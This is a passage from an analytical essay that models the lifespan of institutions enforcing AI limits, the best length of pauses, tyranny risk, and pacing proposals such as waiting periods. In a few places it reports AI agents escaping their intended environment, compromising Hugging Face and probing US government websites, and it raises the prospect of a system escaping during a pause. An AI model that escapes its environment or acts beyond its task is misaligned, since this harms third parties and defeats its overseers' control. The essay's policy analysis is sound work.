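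The dates behind these averages are uncertain. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasts ten centuries in Arbesman's data and about twenty in Ciliberti's. Rome lasts four in one and more than ten in the other. Ciliberti also counts each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. A constant hazard doesn't fully explain the longest-lived empires either. With a mean lifespan of 298 years, only about one empire in 800 should last 2,000 years, but two of the 168 did or came close.

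*The vulnerability of aging states* finds that the rate does change with age. Marten Scheffer, its lead author, and colleagues analysed 324 pre-modern states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A state's risk of ending rose for about 200 years and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, argues that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, which bring down a society only if it is already weak internally. If enforcement bodies age in the same way, surviving their first decades, when the risk is lowest, will make them look more durable than they are.

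The table converts these findings into closure rates, on the assumption that each rate is constant.

| Institution | Evidence | Yearly chance of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | Half last more than 19 years | 3.6% | 2.6% | practically zero |
| International organizations from before 1900 | 11 of 24 still operating in 2015 | 0.7% or less | 51% or more | 0.1% or more |
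| Ancient empires (Arbesman, in Discover) | Mean of 220 years | 0.45% | 63% | 1.1% |
| Empires of all periods (Ciliberti) | Mean of 298 years | 0.34% | 71% | 3.5% |

Safety depends on whether the limits lapse, which can differ from whether the institution ends. More than a quarter of the international organizations that ended had a successor that took over their work. The League of Nations formally dissolved in 1946, after the United Nations had already started, so there was no formal gap between them. But the League had been unable to keep the peace for years by then, and the Second World War happened during that time. An organization can also exist for years without doing anything. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and started again in 2012.

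### Treaties of unlimited duration

Arms control treaties are closer to what an agreement on AI would look like, and several have had no end date. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002, 30 years after signing.

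The treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had no end date. It lasted 31 years, until the United States left, but much of its benefit came in the first three, when the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. If either country wanted such missiles again, it had to build new ones. A treaty that requires countries to destroy equipment leaves some protection after it ends, which a treaty that only forbids an activity may not.

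The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, began with a time limit. It took effect in 1970, and after 25 years its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, but every member could still withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea had announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving, and claimed that it needed to give only the one remaining day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

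The two treaties that began with unlimited duration lasted about 30 years each, while the one that began with a fixed term has lasted 56. Three cases can't establish much, but they suggest that the duration clause isn't what determines how long a treaty lasts. The members' interests and the consequences of leaving probably matter far more.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examined withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one member's departure need not affect how long an organization lasts. Several departures raise the risk that it will end, although the exit of a region's dominant power can prompt reforms that strengthen it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's exit, consistent with the finding on single departures, but North Korea still got the bomb. If one government could use a technology to destroy everyone, a single exit may be as bad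 as the collapse of the whole treaty.

### An institution that lapses and returns

People often rebuild institutions that have failed. The simplest model that includes this has two states, one in which an institution is enforcing limits and one in which it has lapsed.

Suppose an institution lasts 100 years on average and takes ten years on average to rebuild. The ambient hazard is 1% a year during a lapse, and the residual hazard is 0.01%. An average cycle of enforcement and lapse then takes 110 years, and its cumulative hazard is

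100 × 0.01% + 10 × 1% = 1% + 10% = 11%.

That averages 0.1% a year over 110 years. Humanity's expected survival rises from 100 years with no institution to about 1,000 (1,080 if the institution is working at the start and 990 if it has just lapsed). But the average hazard never falls, so ruin is still certain eventually.

The lapses take up only one-eleventh of the time but account for ten-elevenths of the hazard. The table shows what happens when only one number in the example changes. The institution is working at the start in every row except the first.

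| Change to the example | Average yearly hazard | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|
| No institution at all | 1% | 100 years |
| No change | 0.1% | 1,080 years |
| No residual hazard while the institution works | 0.09% | 1,200 years |
| Rebuilding takes 5 years | 0.06% | 1,820 years |
| The institution lasts 200 years | 0.06% | 1,890 years |
| The institution lasts 298 years, like Ciliberti's empires | 0.04% | 2,540 years |
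| The institution closes at the rate of constitutions, 3.6% a year | 0.27% | 390 years |
| Rebuilding takes 50 years | 0.34% | 390 years |
| The ambient hazard during a lapse is 5% | 0.46% | 310 years |

Perfect inspectors would add only about 120 years. Rebuilding the institution twice as fast would add more than 700, almost as much as making it last twice as long, and may be much easier. Governments could, for example, keep trained inspectors on their own payrolls or agree in advance on what happens to the monitoring equipment if the treaty fails.

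The row with a 5% ambient hazard is the most worrying for AI, because falling compute requirements could make a lapse more dangerous than the years before the ban. The model also assumes that lapses happen at random. If they happen mostly in wartime, as the record of international organizations suggests, that will also make the hazard during them higher than average.

Catastrophe remains certain eventually even if each new institution lasts longer than the last. In the example, each lapse has about a 9% chance of ending in catastrophe. If enforcement is perfect between lapses and each institution lasts twice as long as the one before, humanity has about a 29% chance of lasting a million years. But the lapses never stop, so one of them eventually ends in catastrophe. For humanity to have a chance of surviving forever, the lapses must either stop or become less dangerous. If each lapse were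 half as dangerous as the last, humanity would have about an 83% chance of surviving all of them.

### Could AI keep an institution going?

The historical data come from institutions run by people. *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on the website of the research group Forethought, concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the work people do) could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

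Their argument addresses each of the usual causes of institutional death. Leaders die and their successors want something else, but software doesn't age, and computers can copy a detailed record of someone's goals without error. Written rules become ambiguous as the world changes, so an institution could store an AI system that understood what the founders meant and run it again whenever a new question came up. Human officials and soldiers may refuse orders or rebel, but AI workers could replace them. The remaining cause is attack from outside, and an institution backed by the world's main economic and military powers would have no rival strong enough to be a serious threat.

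The claim about copying is the easiest to check. Suppose the institution keeps five copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of corruption every year, and once a year it repairs any damaged copy to match the majority. It loses the goals only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. With eleven copies, the chance is about 1 in 2 billion.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is reasonable for damage to storage but not for mistakes in the original. If the founders misdescribed what they wanted, or the AI misunderstood them, all eleven copies would contain the same mistake, and the yearly repairs would preserve it. The assumption also fails if a security flaw lets an attacker change every copy at once.

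Timing is also a problem when AI is itself the danger. The institution would need AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, even after thousands of years in charge. If people already knew how to build such systems, much of the reason for strict limits on AI would be gone. If they didn't, handing enforcement to AI could cause the catastrophe that the limits were meant to prevent. AI could therefore do more to perpetuate an institution guarding against engineered germs, say, than one holding back superintelligence.

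Even so, the argument is strong enough that past lifespans are a poor guide to a world with reliable AGI. The history of constitutions doesn't show that a digital institution must fail within a few centuries. But a durable institution wouldn't be enough to ensure humanity's survival. In the two-state example, an institution that lasted a million years on average would raise humanity's expected survival only to about 10,000 years, because a hazard of 0.01% a year would remain.

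### A world in chains

A nearly indestructible institution would be beneficial only if it stayed good. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Toby Ord describes "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and forces people into extremely constrained lives. He counts this as an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovers.

Past totalitarian regimes didn't last. On Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. For Caplan, whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or were just unlucky depends on how they ended. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that usually either a foreign army defeated the regime or someone less committed replaced the old dictator, as Khrushchev replaced Stalin. The new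 leaders were open to reform partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better.

A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals, and the technologies that *AGI and Lock-in* describes could solve the problem of succession. So the changes that would let a good institution last for thousands of years would also preserve a terrible one.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. The figure comes from a chapter he later quoted on Econlib (2008), and he admitted that it involved a lot of guesswork. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, it is about 0.005% a year. But the 5% covers futures with and without a world government, and the danger must be greater if one forms. For example, if a world government had a 20% chance of forming and the danger were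 negligible without one, the chance of lasting tyranny under a world government would be 25%.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, thinks the risk is much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting tyrannies wouldn't be perpetual. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Caplan required a tyranny to last only a thousand years. Ord would call one a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe if humanity still has all its chances of a good future when the tyranny ends. A world government that fell as easily as Ciliberti's empires would have only a 3.5% chance of lasting a thousand years, so most tyrannies would be dark ages unless technology made them much more durable. Ord thinks it might, since AI could monitor everything that happens in public, though encryption and the internet also help rebels.

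A safety institution could become a tyranny without anyone intending it. 80,000 Hours warns in a later version of its article that monitoring and enforcement bodies centralize power, which totalitarians could capture. They might not even have to seize it. Caplan says fascist and communist movements both rose by persuading people that a grave danger demanded great sacrifices. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could justify a world government in the same way, and concludes that uniting against threats to humanity may be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

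That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because it depends on how large the threats are. Caplan wrote in the same post that of all the dangers in the book that contained his chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who shared his 2008 view of AI would see little reason to accept even a small risk of tyranny to contain it.

An institution could also do great harm by mistake. Ord points out that people normally learn by trial and error, which they can't do with existential catastrophes. A body that acted fully on this point might become so cautious that it overreached and cut off much of humanity's potential without anyone noticing. A country that wrongly bans a useful technology can see its neighbours benefit from it and change its mind, but if a world authority bans it everywhere, no country is left to show the others its benefits. The authority could also wrongly approve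 something dangerous and expose every country to it.

### Is tyranny better or worse than extinction?

An institution that enforces limits makes humanity safer only if

residual hazard + added danger < ambient hazard.

The added danger is the yearly chance that the institution itself causes an existential catastrophe, including a lasting tyranny. The sum should also account for lapses, so for an institution like the one in the two-state example, the average hazard of 0.1% should replace the residual hazard.

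The sum treats tyranny and extinction as equally bad. Many people would disagree, and they can multiply the added danger by a weight, w, for how bad a lasting tyranny would be compared with extinction. Someone who thinks most lives under it would still be worth living might set w at 0.1, while someone who thinks endless oppression is far worse than nonexistence might set it at 10. According to 80,000 Hours, a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly even worse.

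The next table shows the highest yearly chance of lasting tyranny that an institution could add and still be worth having, if it cuts the ambient hazard by 90%. The two lower hazard rates come from forecasts of extinction from AI, one by a group chosen because its members were concerned about the risk and the other by superforecasters.

| Ambient hazard | Tyranny a tenth as bad as extinction | Equally bad | Ten times as bad |
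|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.38% a year (concerned group) | 3.4% | 0.34% | 0.034% |
| 0.005% a year (superforecasters) | 0.045% | 0.0045% | 0.00045% |

Caplan's 5% over a thousand years, or about 0.005% a year, passes easily in the first two rows. A 25% chance over a thousand years, or about 0.03% a year, also passes, but only just if the ambient hazard is 0.38% and tyranny is ten times as bad as extinction. At the superforecasters' rate, even Caplan's 5% is slightly too high unless tyranny is less bad than extinction. The size of the ambient hazard therefore matters as much as how bad tyranny is. People who disagree about world government may agree about the badness of tyranny but expect different levels of danger from AI.

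The philosopher Michael Huemer weighs the risks the opposite way from Caplan. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he calls the need to avoid extinction the one argument against libertarianism that he finds hard to answer. Like Bostrom, he worries that technology will let a single person destroy everything. He argues that controls on a few specific technologies, or defences against them, won't be enough because nobody can foresee every method of attack, and that the remaining option is to monitor everyone closely.

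Huemer bases his weighting on the number of people who might live in the future. If humanity lasted another million years at about its present size, there would be some 100 trillion future lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Compared with that, a loss of privacy looks small. But the same multiplication applies to tyranny. If those 100 trillion people would spend their lives under a brutal regime, a one-in-a-million chance of creating it is also an enormous expected harm. Huemer can set w low only because he has in mind an intrusive state, not a murderous one. He says he isn't defending concentration camps or a ban on criticizing the government. But a later ruler could put the same surveillance to much worse use, as Bostrom concedes.

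The added danger should exclude any tyranny that would have happened without the institution, which is a further correction in its favour. If limits on AI stopped a few people from taking over the world with a superintelligence, the institution could reduce the total risk of tyranny, making the added danger negative.

### What safeguards can do

Defenders of a strong institution can reply that its dangers depend on its design. Huemer says that the monitoring should apply especially to government officials, which would make it harder for them to abuse their power. Ord suggests giving representatives of future generations seats in legislatures. These representatives would have reason to object both to reckless risks and to a regime that might last for centuries, but if the institution that chose them had been captured, it would choose its own supporters.

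Dividing power among institutions reduces risk only if the rule for combining their decisions suits the danger. Suppose ten national regulators each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a technology that could destroy the world. If one approval is enough for somebody to build it, the chance of disaster is 40%, compared with 5% for a single regulator. If all ten must approve, the chance is about 1 in 10 trillion. So dangerous projects should need everyone's consent, but action against a violator should not. If five bodies must all agree to stop a secret laboratory, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they will fail to act 23% of the time.

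Independent countries are another safeguard. Caplan opposes merging nations into larger unions because foreign rivals and freer neighbours helped end past tyrannies. An agreement among separate states, with inspectors who can check computer chips but can't arrest anyone, would preserve most of this protection and be easier to leave or defy than a world government. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, but isn't sure how to balance the two.

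That trade depends largely on how easily people can get rid of the institution. Suppose an authority would otherwise last forever with a residual hazard of 0.01% a year, but has a 0.1% yearly chance of turning into a lasting tyranny. The total is 0.11%. Now suppose its members must vote every ten years to renew it, and each vote has a 5% chance of failing. The authority then lasts about 200 years on average. If rebuilding it takes ten years and the ambient hazard is 1%, the average hazard before counting tyranny rises from 0.01% to about 0.06%. But if the votes also cut the yearly risk of tyranny to 0.01%, the total falls to about 0.07%, so the less durable authority is safer. At an ambient hazard of 5%, the added danger during lapses would outweigh the reduced risk of tyranny.

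A ruler who had captured the authority would try to cancel the next vote, so the member states would need some means of refusing, such as their own armies or control of the factories that make the authority's chips. A state could also use those means to break the limits.

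## When would a temporary institution be enough?

A vote on whether to renew an institution makes sense only if its members might one day be right to close it. Whether closing it would be right depends on what happens to the danger while the institution operates and after it closes.

Suppose an institution enforces limits for a fixed number of years and then closes for good. The world faces the residual hazard while the institution operates and the ambient hazard afterwards. The ambient hazard starts at 1% a year and the residual hazard at 0.1%. These starting values are invented and matter less than how the hazards change over time.

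### Five ways the danger could change

If the ambient hazard stays at 1% a year forever, 40 years of enforcement raises humanity's expected survival from 100 years to about 135, though ruin is still certain eventually. Humanity survives an average of 39 of those 40 years, and it has a 96% chance of reaching the end of enforcement, when it can expect another 100 years.

Now suppose the ambient hazard halves every 20 years whether or not anyone enforces limits, perhaps because defences improve. With no institution, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.289, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 25%. With 40 years of enforcement, the cumulative hazard is 0.04 during those years and 0.072, a quarter of the original total, afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls to 10.6%.

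Enforcement for 66 years gives the lowest total chance of ruin, 9.1%. By then the ambient hazard has fallen to 0.1% a year, and after that the institution is more dangerous than the technology it controls. Keeping it open for more than about 290 years would be riskier than never having had it, and keeping it open forever would make ruin certain.

Enforcing limits could be riskier than not enforcing them, because the institution itself can create risk. It might turn into a tyranny, for example, or hold back a technology that would protect people from something else. A residual hazard fixed at 0.1% makes sense only if much of it comes from the institution. If it came only from violators whom inspectors miss, it could never exceed the ambient hazard.

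A permanent institution is safest if it adds no danger and its inspectors always stop nine-tenths of whatever danger exists. The remaining hazard then halves every 20 years, just as the original hazard does. But almost all of the benefit comes in the first 200 years. Closing the institution then would leave a 2.87% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.84% if it never closed. If the institution added a danger of just 1 in 100,000 a year, the best time to close it would be after 196 years.

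Enforcement can also increase the total risk. Suppose the danger would have halved every 20 years because people were learning to handle the technology, but the limits stop them from learning. When the limits end after 40 years, the ambient hazard is still 1%. The world then faces all the danger it would have faced without the limits, in addition to the cumulative hazard of 0.04 from the enforcement period, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 25% to 28%.

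The limits might instead give safety researchers time to work, so that the ambient hazard falls twice as fast. It would then halve every ten years during enforcement and reach a sixteenth of its starting level after 40 years. Even if the decline slowed to its normal pace afterwards, the chance of catastrophe would be only 5.6%.

| What happens to the danger | Chance of catastrophe with no institution | With 40 years of enforcement | Best length of enforcement | With enforcement forever |
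|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never fades | 100% | 100% | No end date, though ruin is only delayed | 100% |
| It fades regardless, and the residual hazard stays at 0.1% | 25% | 10.6% | 66 years (9.1%) | 100% |
| It fades regardless, and the residual hazard is always a tenth of it | 25% | 9.0% | Forever | 2.8% |
| It would fade, but enforcement stops the progress | 25% | 28% | None | 100% |
| It fades twice as fast during enforcement | 25% | 5.6% | 43 years (5.6%) | 100% |

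We may not know in advance whether limits would stall safety research or speed it up. Forty years of enforcement is still worth trying if the chance that limits would double the pace of research is above about 13%, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. If a review after ten years could tell that research had stalled, closing the institution then would lower the chance of catastrophe from 28% to 25.8%.

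### When to stop

Another year of enforcement is worth having if

residual hazard this year < total danger left if enforcement ends now − total danger left if it ends next year.

"Total danger left" means the sum of the ambient hazard in every year after the institution closes. If the danger fades at its own pace, keeping the institution open for another year removes that year's ambient hazard from the total. The institution should therefore close when the ambient hazard has fallen to the residual hazard, which takes 66 years in the example.

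If enforcement stops progress, waiting removes nothing from the total, so the institution should never open. If enforcement doubles the pace of progress, a year of waiting removes twice the year's ambient hazard. The institution should then stay open until the ambient hazard falls to half the residual hazard, or 0.05%, which takes 43 years. An institution that speeds up safety research should therefore stay open for a while after it has become the greater danger, because the research will protect everyone who lives later.

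The rule covers only the next year. If researchers might make no progress for ten years and then solve the problem, each of those years would fail the test even though waiting was right. The people deciding must also compare closing now with closing at much later dates.

In the example where the danger fades on its own, closing the institution too early does more harm than closing it too late. Closing after 20 years, which is 46 years too soon, leaves a 15.2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 11.2% for closing 46 years too late. This is because closing early leaves more dangerous years unprotected, while each extra year of staying open carries a risk of only 0.1%.

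The danger may also jump when the limits end, if chips and algorithms have kept improving in the meantime. In the same example, an institution that stopped enforcement after 40 years would still have done more good than harm if the ambient hazard were then up to 3.4 times its expected level. That margin is small for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 3.4 in about 13 months.

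### Waiting to launch a superintelligence

Much of the danger from advanced AI may be a transition risk, incurred when somebody launches a superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to lower that risk, but other dangers continue in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a rule from a 2021 model by Binder for launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose a launch today has a 90% chance of going well and another year's work would raise that to 91.8%, a proportional improvement of 2%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the other dangers come to less than 2% a year.

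Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk of extinction, research halves that risk every five years, and all other extinction risks add up to 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is then after 24 years, when the total risk, including the risk of waiting, is about 3%.

Bostrom arrives at much shorter waits because he counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend that to about 1,400 years. On those numbers, launching superintelligence immediately raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

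With Bostrom's life expectancies, the best wait in the example drops from 24 years to about two. The launch risk and the pace of research stay the same, but the yearly risk of waiting is now each person's own chance of dying, about 2.5%, instead of humanity's 0.1%. People who agree completely about AI could therefore favor pauses that differ in length by a factor of ten.

The longer wait is the relevant one for humanity's survival, since ageing kills individuals but doesn't threaten the species. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, but notes his 2003 argument that very long delays can be right from their point of view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a little unfair, because for many of the settings Bostrom tries, he recommends a pause once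 AGI exists.

The difference in viewpoint also matters for who should decide. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a launch risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more. Safer methods might then fail to lower the total risk, because such people might respond by launching sooner. This is a good reason not to let those who would personally gain most from a launch decide when a pause ends.

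### Would a pause help or hinder safety research?

A pause on AI could do harm if researchers can only learn to make powerful AI safe by working on it. In his more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that researchers make moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because they can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at the earlier moderate pace, and very slow progress after that.

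Based on these assumptions, he advises going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", or reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. The best pause often lasts a few months or a few years. An earlier pause would use up people's patience when researchers could learn less.

The phases are Bostrom's guesses, however, and pausing with a finished AGI in the laboratory has its own dangers. Somebody might steal the system, a rival might launch first, or the system might escape while researchers study it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents had already escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. The residual hazard could therefore be much higher during a late pause than during an early one. One month with a 2% chance of catastrophe would be about as dangerous as 20 years at 0.1% a year.

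A little evidence suggests that slowing down helps safety work. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to at least January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This looks more like the version in which enforcement speeds up progress than the one in which enforcement stops it. But extra staff can speed up security fixes, and nobody knows whether they can do the same for alignment, where the problem may be a lack of good ideas.

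### What would have changed by the end?

The proposals differ mainly in what they expect to happen during the delay. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, sets the longest fixed period, with first measures that are meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Once those institutions were in place, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design.

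In the version of the model where enforcement doubles the pace of research, 20 years of enforcement cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 8.8%. But the plan requires an oversight system that does not collapse over time, so the 20 years are a deadline for building a lasting institution.

A plan from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the company risk caps, would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Development would continue, so researchers would have new systems to study throughout. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

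The more modest "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to buy time to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation and does not call for a change of pace now.

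In terms of the model, the signatories want the ability to start enforcement before they commit to how long it would last. That is sensible if nobody yet knows how fast the danger will fall, since building the tools takes time and an unused tool is a small burden. But it leaves open whether the limits would ever end.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks developers and governments can make the risks of AI very small, though never exactly zero, by making the right choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He wants to slow development but opposes stopping or pausing it, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

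Amodei is right that the hazard isn't a fixed property of the technology. But every developer who can build a dangerous system has to make the choices that lower it, and keep making them. A low hazard that depends on continued good behaviour is still a residual hazard. It becomes a low ambient hazard only if developers would behave as well without rules, or if their mistakes could no longer do much damage.

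### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Amodei's main proposal for slowing down is a legal waiting period. A company could not use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones for the first 60 to 90 days after finishing it, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can follow. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

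Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment. It covers only capabilities research, so safety researchers can use the new model during the wait. With each new model, they therefore get a small version of the head start that Bostrom recommends.

The delay is short, though. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses the group's forecasting model to project that waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept the rule throughout. The delay in training its next model would gain only two or three days, because the rest of its research continued.

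Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results from the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities.

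The safety gained from a 126-day delay depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. If researchers halve the risk every 20 years, the delay lowers it by about 1%. If they halve it every year, the delay lowers it by about a fifth, while an extra two years would lower it by three-quarters. To halve the risk in 126 days, they would have to make progress about as fast as Bostrom imagines for the first months after AGI.

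Häggström thinks both waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he roughly calculates that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and all progress stops for 14 days each time, the total delay is 84 days. He thinks the company should stop unilaterally instead of waiting for its competitors to agree.

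Lifland calls the waiting period helpful but wants it to be longer, and he sees value in practising the technique. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the slowdown probably requires an international agreement. If he's right about how long the slowdown must last, a national law can't provide enough time by itself.

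The waiting period is also hard to classify as temporary or permanent. Each wait ends after a set number of days, but the law that imposes it would stay in force for every later model, so the institution enforcing it would be permanent.

### A date or a condition?

An institution can close on a fixed date or when some condition is met. A condition works better if people don't know how fast the danger will fall but can measure it as they go. Suppose the ambient hazard starts at 1% and is equally likely to halve every 10, 20 or 40 years, while the residual hazard stays at 0.1%. The best fixed date is about 80 years away, which leaves a 12.4% chance of catastrophe. Closing when the ambient hazard reaches 0.1%, which takes between 33 and 133 years, lowers that to 10.4%.

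The gain depends on choosing a condition based on how much danger remains. In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI companies to agree on a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify, and to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. This condition compares how fast safety and capability are improving. If safety is improving faster, the danger is presumably falling, but it may still be very high. In the example where the hazard halves every 20 years, the danger is falling from the first day, so this kind of condition would end enforcement immediately and leave the full 25% chance of catastrophe.

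OpenAI's pauses show how a condition for resuming works in practice. In September 2026, the company stopped training its latest models after finding that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. It was the company's second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. It resumed training within a month, with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

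That pause ended after a specific change, which a fixed end date would not have guaranteed. But OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it had met it. The change also addressed a known problem, and the next model might cause a different one. Shortly before the pause, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Barring internet access doesn't solve either problem, although it may make failures less harmful.

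A more demanding version would require a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a later goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

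Tests can also mislead the people who rely on them. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test an AGI each time they have cut its risk by another 20%, and the chance of failing a test equals the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk passes one test in five, so repeated testing soon exposes it. A system with a 20% risk passes four times in five, and one with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten. Developers can't reliably tell those two apart with a handful of tests. Such tests can prevent a reckless launch, but they can't show that the risk has fallen to 1%, let alone 0.1%.

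Testing helps in Bostrom's model because developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. This is hard to guarantee when a company has spent billions of dollars on a model and a competitor is about to release its own.

Lifland and Amodei want governments to have the power to block dangerous training and deployment. Lifland expects contested judgement calls because so little is known about measuring these risks, but he prefers them to letting companies judge themselves. For now, he favours limits on the computing power companies use for AI research over rules that depend on safety cases. This seems right while nobody can measure the risk well. Inspectors can count chips today, and governments can wait to set the condition for lifting the limit until someone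 has a reliable way to check it.

Lifland's plan also includes a condition for abandoning the pause. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Most discussions of temporary limits consider only how they might end in success. An institution also needs a plan for when enforcement is failing and the residual hazard has risen close to the ambient one, since its members would otherwise be accepting the limits for very little protection.

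### Would a temporary institution really close?

An institution may stay open after it has met its goal. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. Governments might introduce a brief moratorium to let safety work catch up, then keep extending it until it became in effect a permanent ban. Humanity would then never get the benefits of superintelligence.

The incentives make this plausible. An official who lifts the limits too soon may be blamed for a disaster, but nobody can identify the people harmed by an unnecessary ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this pattern, since its members replaced its 25-year term with an indefinite one. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would be even harder to end, because the United States and China would both have to vote to relax it, and either could refuse in order to hold back the other.

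The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause could become permanent even if governments lifted it on time. Rapid progress in AI depends on investors' enthusiasm, on this view, and a pause would end that enthusiasm and make the boom hard to restart. This may be true of the current level of spending. But computing would continue to get cheaper, as wolajacy accepts, so a later generation could build the same systems for less. A slow restart would also make the end of a pause safer, because the danger would rise less sharply when the limits were lifted.

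The pauses so far have had the opposite problem. Anthropic waits 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time, and that it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But a company that pauses alone bears the commercial cost of every extra day, which gives it a strong reason to judge its progress satisfactory. Governments may not press it to wait. Condon reports that President Trump, after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to coordinate on AI safety, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

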